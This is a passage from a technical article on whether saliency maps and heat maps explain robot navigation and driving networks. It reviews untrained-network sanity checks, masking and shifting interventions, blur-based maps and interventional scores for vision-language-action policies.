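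$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right),$$

and the total over all the numbers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A familiar frame with $m = 0.2$ and $s = 1$ contributes 0.02, while an unfamiliar one with $m = 3$ contributes 4.5. Wang and colleagues use the total as a score for unfamiliar input. Training keeps the score low on familiar frames, but nothing forces it to be high on unfamiliar ones, so whether it rises there has to be tested.

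At each step the robot does the following:

1. It compares the score with a threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold from held-out successful runs, so that a familiar stretch of driving exceeds it only with a chosen small probability.
2. If the score is too high, it applies Grad-CAM to the score, using the last layer of the image encoder.
3. It divides the heat map into left, centre and right, adds up the values in each part and marks the parts whose total exceeds a limit.
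4. If the right part is marked, the robot rotates left, and if the left part is marked, it rotates right. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse.
5. If the scene still looks unfamiliar after a set number of attempts, it stops and asks for help.

The ReLU in Grad-CAM causes no difficulty here because it keeps only positive contributions, and the robot only needs to identify what makes the scene more unfamiliar. For a steering angle, contributions in both directions matter.

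### Finding the failure

Wang and colleagues trained on 30 hours of driving by human operators and defined four types of failure. The camera images may go black, which the robot can't fix. The path may be blocked, either by a local obstruction that the robot can get around in a few moves or by a dead end. A person or object may suddenly appear close by. For policies that receive their goal as a photograph, the place it shows may be out of reach.

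The first test of detection and localisation used 180 recorded runs of ten seconds each. Half contained one of the first three types of failure, starting at the eighth second. Annotators marked which third of the image contained the cause. InFeR ran on two policies, DECISION (the controller with memory layers at several depths) and a later version of Intention-Net. The comparison methods were a model that estimates how probable each image is, a detector that responds to novel combinations of image and action, and two kinds of autoencoder scored by their reconstruction error.

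InFeR with DECISION was clearly the best at detection. The same autoencoder, with identical weights, found and located failures better when scored with KL and Grad-CAM than with its reconstruction error, which picked out fine texture wherever it occurred. Training on actions also seems to have helped with localisation. In one example, the autoencoder's Grad-CAM map highlighted texture on the floor, while InFeR's highlighted the closed door that blocked the way.

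InFeR also made mistakes in these runs. It was sensitive to chairs and tables and in some examples raised the alarm before anything had gone wrong.

Wang and colleagues later replaced Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, which adds up only the positive gradients and gives each position its own coefficient. Plain Grad-CAM averages over the whole map, which can dilute a feature that is active in only a few cells, such as a person's leg at the edge of the frame. The change improved localisation, especially for the Intention-Net policy, and both policies then beat all the other methods at this task. Grad-CAM++ would be a poor choice for a steering angle, because a channel that pushes right in one place and left in another would get a positive weight from the first place, and the map for "right" would then highlight both places.

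### Recovering on a real robot

The recovery tests used the four-legged robot Spot, with three cameras that together covered 140 degrees, and 20 trials for each type of failure. Wang and colleagues compared DECISION with GNM, a navigation policy that receives a goal photograph, and with a "blind" version of DECISION that used the same alarm but ignored the heat map and chose its corrective moves at random. The table gives the number of trials out of 20 in which the robot recovered or, where recovery was impossible, asked for help.

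| Failure | DECISION with heat map | DECISION, random moves | GNM with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera images | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | 19 | 15 | – |
| Local obstruction | 15 | 11 | – |
| Sudden obstacle close by | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| Unreachable goal photograph | – | – | 19 |

In all three systems, the alarm went off in every trial except two of the 20 with sudden obstacles. Among the 18 detected obstacles, DECISION recovered 17 times with the heat map and 11 times without it. If the map made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The gaps for the other two types of failure where the versions differ are less certain individually, but across all three types, DECISION recovered in 51 of 60 trials with the map and 37 of 60 without it. The map also cut the average time for local obstructions from about 12 seconds to 7.

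The retraining only slightly reduced performance in ordinary driving. The success rate stayed at 90% on one of DECISION's original tasks and fell from 90% to 80% on another.

Wang and colleagues then sent the robot along a 300-metre route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park with forest paths. It finished without human help after recovering from three failures: it got stuck among clutter, got stuck in a corner, and headed for a type of railing that wasn't in its training data. The run shows that the system can work over a long distance, but without runs of plain DECISION on the same route, we can't tell how much the heat map contributed.

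Most remaining errors with DECISION occurred at local obstructions. False highlights in the heat map sometimes steered the robot back into the place it was trying to leave. Wang and colleagues suggest smoothing the map over time or giving the recovery procedure a memory. GNM did worse than DECISION with sudden obstacles, perhaps because its feature maps are coarser.

The comparison with random moves is stronger evidence than any of the example pictures in this field, because the heat map changed what the robot did and the outcome was measured. It shows that the map contains usable information about which side the obstacle is on, though that information can be crude because the robot chooses among only three moves. Some of the benefit may also come from the recovery rule, which backs the robot up whenever neither side is marked. Backing up is sensible when a person is directly ahead, and the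 random version did it only some of the time. Running the same rule with the heat map mirrored left to right would isolate the map's contribution, because a robot that relies on the map should then turn towards the obstacle.

Even a perfect result in that test would not explain how the policy normally steers, because InFeR takes gradients of the unfamiliarity score rather than the steering command. If chairs are common in the training data, a policy could steer around one correctly on every run while the chair stayed dark in the heat map.

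## Would an untrained network give the same picture?

For some kinds of picture, an untrained network would give the same or nearly the same result. It has the same layers as a trained network, but its weights are random numbers. If it also marks the line between wall and floor, the lines in Gao and colleagues' pictures of Intention-Net are no evidence that training taught the policy to find them. The policy might still rely on the wall line, but the pictures couldn't show that it does.

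### Edges without training

A filter can respond to edges without training. For example, a filter with the arbitrary weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0.1 gives −0.5 on a plain floor with pixel values 5, 5 and 5, and −0.9 on a plain wall with values 9, 9 and 9. The ReLU sets both to zero. Where the wall meets the floor and the values are 9, 5 and 5, the filter gives 1.9. About half of all random filters have weights with a negative sum. If the pixel values are positive and there is no bias, these filters output zero after the ReLU on every plain surface and can respond only where the brightness changes.

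Whole networks with random weights also produce maps that look meaningful. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) added up the feature maps of an untrained ResNet-50 and found that the sum could locate objects in photographs, sometimes several in one picture. Three random draws of the weights gave similar results. Intention-Net uses the same type of network, and its overlays may come from the same procedure, if "projecting all activated features" means adding up the feature maps.

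Random filters may pick out objects because objects usually have more edges and texture than their backgrounds. If so, random weights are less likely to highlight bare floor than wall lines. Gao and colleagues' tentative remark about free space in the highest layer could therefore be the more informative of their two observations.

### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down until no trained weights remained, and also one at a time, leaving the rest intact.

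In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that stays the same under either change can't explain what the original network learned.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps. They compared maps by four measures: the rank correlation of the pixel values, the same correlation with the signs removed, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions. Plain gradient maps scored close to zero on all four when compared with random noise, so a clearly higher score means a real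 resemblance.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Outlines stay, signs change | Outlines stay, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, although the SSIM scores of its maps for Inception v3 stayed in the same high range as those of guided backpropagation.

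The third row matters for steering because the sign distinguishes a push to the left from a push to the right. Randomising just the top layers destroyed the agreement between signs, while the outline of a bird stayed visible for many more randomisation steps. A heat map that shows only the size of each value would hide the change in sign.

One of the examples is a network trained to estimate a child's age in months from an X-ray. Its output is a number, as in steering. Guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture for this network as for one with entirely random weights.

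Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. They explain the resemblance using a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter and adds up its positive responses. Each pixel contributes to nine responses, and the gradient at that pixel depends only on which of the nine are above zero. On a plain wall this pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat there and changes only at edges.

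For an activation overlay, a fair weight test has to randomise the displayed layer and every layer before it. An overlay of Intention-Net's 9th layer depends only on the first nine layers, so randomising from the output downwards would leave it unchanged until the process reached that layer. Those unchanged overlays wouldn't show whether the first nine layers had learned anything.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

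Nie and colleagues prove their result for a random network with three layers: the image, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a fully connected output layer. For each patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to the patch and have a positive weight in the chosen output.

An example with two-pixel patches shows why this returns the patch. There are four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all with an output weight of 1. The patch (2, 0) switches on the first two filters, whose second components cancel, so their sum, (2, 0), points in the same direction as the patch. The patch (0, 6) switches on the first and third filters, whose sum is (0, 2). This sum also points in the right direction, but it does not preserve the patch's brightness.

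With many random filters, the same cancellation happens on average. If every weight $w$ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread $c$, then for a patch $y$

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w\cdot \mathbf{1}(w^{T}y>0)\,\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

where filters that did not respond count as zero and $\lVert y\rVert$ is the length of the patch as a vector. The output weights are random too, but guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, so on average they multiply the result by a positive constant. Putting the patches back in place and adding up the overlaps then gives approximately the input image, whichever output the picture was meant to explain.

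The last step assumes that all patches have the same length. Patches in a real photograph differ in length, so the result should look more like a copy of the photograph with its brightness evened out.

The plain gradient keeps the negative output weights as well. If the two filters that respond to the patch (2, 0) have output weights of 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which is unrelated to the patch. In a large random network, the gradient is noise.

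The deconvnet drops negative output weights but includes filters that did not respond. In the example it adds up all four filters and gets (0, 0), and with random weights it also produces noise. With max pooling, however, the recorded switches send most of the signal back through places where the filters did respond, because a filter's value is zero where it did not respond, and zero is unlikely to be the largest value in a pooling block. The deconvnet then behaves much like guided backpropagation, but not exactly, and the difference may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

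The copy becomes more accurate with more filters. For filters with $p$ weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ filters, ignoring some further factors. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 would need about 27/0.1² = 2,700 filters.

This is an upper limit, and far fewer can be enough for a recognisable picture. In their experiments, 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 gave a better picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units. A standard ResNet-50 starts with 64 filters of that size. When Nie and colleagues tried a ResNet-50 with random weights, guided backpropagation again reproduced the photograph, with some grid-like texture added. If Gao and colleagues used a backward pass of this kind, an untrained network would probably have produced the corridor's wall lines too.

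Training affects these pictures. In the classifier VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced every detail of the photograph when the weights were random, but left out much of the background when they were trained. Trained early filters tend not to respond to patches without edges, and later ones filter out more. Adebayo and colleagues saw almost no change in the pictures from their own networks, so the size of this effect seems to vary.

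Nie and colleagues then kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised only the fully connected ones, and the picture stayed almost the same. A guided picture of a steering network could therefore show something about which patterns its filters pass on, but very little about how the steering command depends on those patterns.

### When the obvious answer is also the right one

A sound method can fail the comparison with an untrained network because of the test images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture. A correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network has nothing else to highlight, so the two maps can be similar.

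Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should highlight different things. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. Only objects from one group, which included the espresso, determined the label. They compared three versions of a ResNet-18: one fine-tuned on the pairs, which reached about 77% accuracy, one trained only on ordinary photographs, and one with random weights. In their examples, the fine-tuned network's map covered only the espresso, while the other two networks' maps covered both photographs. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation showed this difference, so both methods passed the test.

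The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, but it is compatible with the theorem, which covers random weights. Fine-tuning can make the convolutional filters block one kind of object, and guided backpropagation then leaves that object out of the map.

Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they argue that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods once the images are fair. Corridor pictures have the same problem as the digits. The line between wall and floor is often the sharpest edge in view and is also sensible for a policy to use, so the maps from a trained and an untrained network could both highlight it for different reasons.

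### Measuring the change

The choice of measure also affects which methods appear to pass. Integrated Gradients multiplies its summed gradients by the input image minus a baseline, which copies the image's outlines into the map whatever the weights are. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues left out this multiplication in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), the similarity between maps from before and after randomisation fell by almost half, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. VisualBackProp's formula also contains the pixel's own value, so its masks would need the same check.

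Noise causes the opposite problem, because noisy maps do well on these measures. SSIM depends on how far two maps vary together, and two unrelated noise patterns don't. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a map of pure noise therefore gets a nearly perfect result. The plain gradient does well partly because its maps are noisy. When Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient.

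Their other objection is to randomising from the top down, because strong activations in the untouched lower layers still tend to dominate the output. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights combine them. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. An accurate map should therefore stay partly the same after this randomisation.

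Skip connections, the shortcuts in a ResNet, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 categories remained clearly correlated with the original scores. They recommend using the test only to check whether the weights affect a map at all.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the test in two ways. One version randomises the network from the first layer upwards and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. Noise in the maps seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

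The second version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how much more disordered a map becomes when all the weights are random,

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. A positive $q$ means that disorder increased, as it should if the map reflects the model. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

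### Object detectors, transformers and game players

The result can depend more on the network than on the method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three networks that draw boxes around objects. They made maps for the object categories and for the box coordinates, which are continuous outputs like a steering angle. They then scored how strongly each map responded to randomised weights. With all four saliency methods, EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with Integrated Gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation, because a checkerboard pattern persisted in its maps.

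The scores come from inspecting maps for 15 images, so they are rough. EfficientDet-D0 also has no ReLUs, where guided backpropagation would drop negative signals, so the method reduced to the plain gradient. Its success there is not evidence of how it would do on PilotNet or Intention-Net.

Transformers may be less prone to the problem because they don't start from small sliding filters. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* reports a large gap between trained and untrained image transformers. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, ran the weight test on a transformer they designed so that each image patch contributes separately to the output. Randomising just the final layer brought the correlation with the original map below 0.5, and it stayed low as they randomised more layers. Ordinary transformers mix information between patches, so this result doesn't carry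 over to the attention maps of navigation transformers.

The weight test also works on networks that choose actions. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied it to four game-playing networks, using 1,000 game states for each. It counted two maps as similar even if one was the inverse of the other. That rule would be a mistake for a steering policy, because inverting a map swaps left and right.

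### A control for Intention-Net

Gao and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network. To settle whether the wall lines reflect training, someone would have to produce four sets of maps from the same corridor frames:

1. the trained policy;
2. a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet;
3. a ResNet-50 with random weights, drawn several times;
4. a plain edge detector.

The comparison should use the same layer, projection rule and colour scale for all three networks. A person would mark the wall–floor line in each frame, and the score would be the map's average brightness near that line divided by its average brightness over the whole frame. The test should follow Yona and Greenfeld by including some frames where the line is faint and there are sharper edges that are irrelevant to the driving, such as posters or stripes on the floor.

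| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The trained policy scores no higher than the edge detector or random weights | The line stands out because it is a sharp edge |
| The trained policy and random weights score alike, both above the edge detector | The network's structure favours the line without training |
| The trained policy and the ImageNet network score alike, both above the other two | General training on photographs is enough |
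| The trained policy scores above all three | Navigation training made the layer favour the line |
| The trained policy scores below the ImageNet network | Navigation training weakened the response to the line |

For the 9th layer, the third result seems most likely, because early filters tend to be similar across tasks. That result would mean that Gao and colleagues' picture shows a general property of image networks, though the wall line could still be useful to the robot. The fourth result would be the most interesting, particularly if it appeared for floor highlights in the last layer.

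A fifth set of maps could come from a policy trained on the same frames with the wrong commands. Shuffling the commands frame by frame would pair nearly identical neighbouring images with conflicting commands, which would be hard for a network to memorise. Shifting all the commands by several minutes would avoid this, because they would still change smoothly from one frame to the next.

Even the fourth result would not show that the robot steers by the line. A map must pass the weight test, because a map that ignores the weights can't show what training put into them. But a map can easily pass without explaining anything. For example, a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator and drew the resulting noise would pass, because it would give a completely different picture for every network.

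A saliency map can depend on the network's trained weights and still mislead. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared saliency maps from two policies for the same robot arm, one of which also received the arm's joint positions. An irrelevant object was highlighted strongly in one policy's map and barely in the other's, but with the object in view, both policies' performance dropped by the same amount, more than 70%.

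## Does the robot act differently when the highlighted region changes?

In the best-known test on a steering network, NVIDIA's team moved the highlighted parts of road images sideways, and PilotNet's steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image. In this kind of test, called an intervention, researchers deliberately change part of the image and measure how the action changes. An intervention can show what the action depends on, which a comparison with an untrained network can't. Its weakness is that the changed image may be unlike anything in the training data.

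### Moving the highlighted pixels

For the 2017 test, Bojarski and colleagues divided each input image into highlighted regions and the rest. To select the highlighted regions, they kept every pixel above a threshold in the VisualBackProp mask, which is made by multiplying the averaged feature maps of all the convolutional layers, and then widened the result by 30 pixels. They shifted only these regions, only the rest, or the whole image, and recorded the median change in PilotNet's predicted $1/r$ over 200 images.

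Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest of the image had a much smaller effect. The researchers concluded that the method finds the regions most important for steering.

Moving parts of the image sideways is a sensible edit for testing a steering network. Lane markings appear further right when a car is too far left, and PilotNet's training data included such views, paired with commands that steer the car back. The edit is therefore expected to change the steering command in a particular direction and by a particular amount. Blacking out the lane markings would show only whether the command changes, not whether the change is correct.

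### What the shift test leaves open

The highlighted region may have been very large. PilotNet's input is 200 pixels wide and 66 high. If the highlighting was expanded by 30 pixels at this resolution, a vertical line one pixel thick would become a band 61 pixels wide, covering about 30% of the frame. Two lane markings far enough apart would cover 61%. Bojarski and colleagues don't report the area. If it was usually more than half the frame, moving it would have nearly the same effect as moving everything, even if the mask were poor. Moving a randomly placed region of the same size and shape would have tested this.

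The two parts also differ in content. The mask favours sharp edges because the shallow layers' maps are part of the product, so the remaining pixels probably contain more plain road and sky. Plain asphalt looks the same after a five-pixel shift, so shifting these pixels may have had little effect because little visibly changed. A better comparison would shift regions chosen by an edge detector, with a threshold that selects the same area as the mask. If shifting those regions changed the steering just as much, the test would show that PilotNet depends on edges but not that VisualBackProp finds the right ones.

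Because the margin is wide, the test supports only the conclusion that something within about 30 pixels of a highlight matters. This is coarser than the "nearly pixel level resolution" that Bojarski and colleagues claim for the method. Near a lane marking, a 30-pixel margin could include the kerb or the wheels of a parked car.

Moving a cut-out also produces an unnatural image. It leaves a gap on one side, covers whatever was on the other, and breaks any line that crosses its border. These faults occur along the same border whichever part moves, so they can't easily explain why moving one part had a much larger effect than moving the other. A smaller concern is that the median could hide poor masks in a large minority of the 200 frames.

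The test is still reasonable evidence that PilotNet's steering depends mainly on things in or near the highlighted regions. It doesn't show that the mask locates those things better than a much simpler method would.

### A strong response with little influence

Zeiler and Fergus provide a counterexample to the idea that the strongest activations mark what matters. As they slid their grey square over each photograph, they recorded the total activity of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image, and the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. If activation and influence went together, both would fall when the square covered the same places.

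The channel's response and the classifier's probability fell together in only one of the three examples, when the square covered a Pomeranian's face. In the car example mentioned earlier, the channel responded to text, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In the third example, the channel responded to people's faces, but covering a dog lowered the probability most. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many channels, so the strongest one need not decide the answer. Three photographs are too few to show how often this happens, but an overlay of the strongest channel would have been misleading in two of them.

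The Pomeranian example also shows a difficulty with covering part of an image, which is that the network still produces an output from whatever remains visible. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". If a steering policy can follow either kerb, covering the left one may hardly change the steering angle, even though the policy was using it.

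### Removing attention that has no effect

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, covered each highlighted region in turn and removed it from the attention map if the steering prediction didn't get worse. Their network, like PilotNet, has five convolutional layers, which reduce an 80 × 160 pixel image to a grid of 10 × 20 cells. An added component multiplies each cell's features by an attention weight, and the 200 weights add up to 1. A recurrent network then predicts the inverse turning radius, $1/r$.

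These weights affect the features directly, but the later layers can still ignore a cell with a large weight. Kim and Canny expect this to happen often. The attention component has to pass on anything that could matter, such as bushes in a place where road signs often stand, and the rest of the network decides whether it does. Their filter works as follows:

1. Enlarge the attention grid to the size of the image and smooth it.
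2. Scatter 500 points over a series of frames, with more points where attention is higher.
3. Group densely packed points into blobs and draw an outline around each.
4. Set every pixel inside one outline to zero, run the network again and measure how much worse its prediction becomes.
5. Keep the blob if covering it made a difference, and delete it otherwise.

The filter deleted 62% of the blobs on driving data from Comma.ai and 58% on data from a Hyundai research centre. More than half of the regions that a viewer would have taken as reasons for the steering therefore had no measurable effect on its accuracy. Adding the attention component did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On the Comma.ai data, the average test error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a PilotNet-style network without it.

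The exact percentages are less certain, because covering one blob at a time can make two lane markings both look irrelevant if either is enough to steer by. Covering all the deleted blobs together would check for this, since the steering should stay the same if none of them matters, but Kim and Canny don't report that test.

The filter also measures the loss of accuracy instead of the change in the command. Suppose the human driver steered 5 degrees and the network predicts 7. If covering a blob changes the prediction to 3 degrees, the error is still 2 degrees, so the filter would delete the blob even though covering it changed the command by 4 degrees.

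Zeroing the pixels causes an error in the opposite direction because it adds a black shape with sharp edges to the road, which could change the steering even if nothing important was underneath. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and Canny describe setting the attention weights to zero instead, which would avoid the black shape.

### Blurring one place at a time

Blurring avoids the hard edges of a black or grey patch. Greydanus and colleagues used it to study game-playing networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). To test the point $(i,j)$, they mix the image $I$ with a blurred copy $A(I)$:

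$$\Phi(I,i,j) = \bigl(1-M_{ij}\bigr)\odot I + M_{ij}\odot A(I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a bell-shaped bump centred on the point, with a spread of 5 pixels, and the blur has a spread of 3 pixels. The image is therefore most blurred at the chosen point and returns smoothly to normal around it.

The change in the network's output is the score for that point, and repeating the test across the image gives a saliency map. For a steering policy $f$, the score could be

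$$S(i,j) = \bigl(f(I) - f(\Phi(I,i,j))\bigr)^2.$$

The game-playing networks have two outputs, a set of action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. Greydanus and colleagues made a map for each, one blue and one red.

They describe the blur as adding "spatial uncertainty". A blurred ball is still roughly visible, but its exact position is harder to determine. But how much information the blur removes depends on what is in the image. A bright line 2 pixels wide loses about three quarters of its contrast under a blur with a spread of 3 pixels. The border between a dark floor and a pale wall becomes softer but stays at the same height, so a policy that judges the distance to a wall by the height of that border might hardly react to the blur.

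Blurring doesn't change plain floor, because averaging equal values returns the same value. A blur map therefore stays dark over the middle of an open floor, even if a box placed there would make the robot stop. This is a serious limitation for navigation, which often depends on the absence of obstacles.

### Testing the explanation instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing networks and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They found experimental support for only 7% of the claims, according to Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

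Atrey and colleagues propose using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing each one with a counterfactual, a version of the situation that differs in one relevant respect. After applying this method to three types of saliency map on Atari games, they recommend using the maps for exploration but not as explanations.

Suppose a robot turns left and the heat map covers a chair on the right. Saying that the robot attends to the chair is compatible with almost anything it might do next, but saying that it turned left to avoid the chair gives predictions that can be tested. The robot should go straight if someone removes the chair, turn right if the chair is on the left, and still turn left if a box of the same size replaces the chair. If the policy actually turns left at that spot in the corridor because of a poster, the robot would still turn left after the chair is removed.

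Beylier and colleagues ran this type of test in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure each object's share of the total relevance. The bricks received about 60% in networks trained with two related algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in networks trained with A2C and PPO. They then recoloured the bricks.

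The DQN and QR-DQN networks' scores fell almost to zero during training, while the A2C and PPO networks' scores hardly changed. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the networks.

The experiment therefore has the equal-area control that the PilotNet test lacks. It also applies the same edit to networks with different maps, so the strange colour alone can't explain the collapse. A remaining alternative explanation is that DQN and QR-DQN networks are more fragile whenever anything in the playing area changes colour. Recolouring an object there that they largely ignore would test that.

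In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues used versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards. Over 100 trials, the trained networks could reach either ball but not both, and they most often went for the ball that had received more attention. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change this preference. Both balls had been present throughout training, so this test doesn't depend on unfamiliar images.

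### Masking in a driving simulator

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a random control to a masking test on a driving network. SPHINX analyzes a driving policy's failures and uses the analysis to generate difficult traffic scenes for that policy. The analysis includes a heat map from CRAFT, which breaks a layer's activity into recurring visual patterns and locates each pattern in the image.

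To check the heat map, Do and colleagues masked its hottest regions in a sequence of 13 frames and recorded the steering again. The steering differed clearly from the original, mostly in the early and middle frames. When they masked the same number of patches at random places, two per frame, the steering barely changed. They conclude that the highlighted regions cause the steering.

Do and colleagues give no averages, and one sequence is weak evidence for that conclusion. Random patches can easily land on sky or empty road, so this control has the same weakness as PilotNet's background control. Masking sharp edges outside the highlighted regions would be a harder test.

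Near the eighth frame, the steering reached about −1.0 in both the original run and the runs with hot regions masked. Do and colleagues think this happened because the overall shape of the scene determined the turn. If −1 is the limit of the steering command, a simpler explanation is that the policy was already steering as hard as it could, so a mask that pushed it further in the same direction would have had no visible effect.

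Retraining on SPHINX's scenes raised the average success rates of four driving policies from 22–37% to 86–93%, well above the rates after retraining on scenes from two other generators. But besides heat maps, SPHINX uses the policy's uncertainty, the steadiness of its commands and data about other vehicles. Running it with heat maps from the wrong frames would show how much the maps contribute.

### Hiding many places at once

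Random masks partly solve the problem of duplicate cues because some masks hide several cues at once. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses random masks to explain vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its Interventional Significance Score (ISS) compares the policy's action on the original image with its actions on many partly blurred copies.

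Let $p$ be the chance that a mask leaves a given patch untouched. For mask $k$, $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if patch $i$ stays sharp and 0 if the mask blurs it, and $\delta_k$ is the squared difference between the original action and the new one. With $N$ masks, the score of patch $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \delta_k\,(1-m_{k,i}).$$

This is roughly the average change in the action over the masks that blur the patch.

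In a made-up example, a road scene contains a left lane marking, a right lane marking and a tree. The policy can steer by either marking, so its action changes only when both are hidden, and then by 1. Hiding one object at a time gives all three a score of zero. If random masks hide each object with a probability of one half, each marking scores 0.5, because half of the masks that hide it also hide the other marking.

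The tree has no effect but scores 0.25 because a quarter of the masks that hide it also hide both markings. A score above zero therefore doesn't by itself show that a patch matters, and the ranking is more informative than the values.

Zhang and colleagues applied ISS to a policy for a simulated robot arm. Computing one map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single action, so they recommend the method for analysis after a run rather than during it. The score also assumes there is one best action. If a robot could pass a pillar on either side, a small blur that switches its route from left to right would produce a large $\delta_k$, even though both routes are fine.

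Zhang and colleagues then measured how many of the highest-scoring patches lay on irrelevant things such as wall colours, reflections and distracting objects. This share correlated with the success rate at −0.77, over 41 tasks with five random seeds each. Policies that depend on irrelevant things may well fail more often, but familiarity could also explain the correlation. The training data contained no examples of 23 of the 41 tasks, and an unfamiliar task could both lower the success rate and scatter the highest-scoring patches. A correlation within the familiar tasks alone would be more convincing. They also tried five cut-offs for "highest-scoring", and −0.77 was the strongest of the five correlations.

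### Navigation models and human judgement

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) adapted ISS to four models that follow written directions through simulated buildings. One is DualVLN, described in *Ground Slow, Move Fast*. The models can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The adapted score measures how far blurring changes the position and heading the robot would reach after its next few steps.

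At 200 decision points, Makowski and colleagues marked by hand the parts of the image that matter for the next action. They then measured what fraction of each map's brightest pixels lay inside the marked parts, and did the same for Integrated Gradients.

| Model | Brightest 1%, ISS | Brightest 1%, Integrated Gradients | Brightest 50%, ISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
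| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

A random map's score would equal the fraction of the image that the marks cover. Makowski and colleagues don't report that fraction, but it can be roughly estimated from the last column. If 34% to 40% of the brighter half is marked, the marks cover at least 17% to 20% of the whole image, and at most 34% to 40% unless the darker half contains more marked pixels than the brighter half. The brightest 1% therefore matches the human marks better than chance for all four models, but between a third and a half of it falls outside them.

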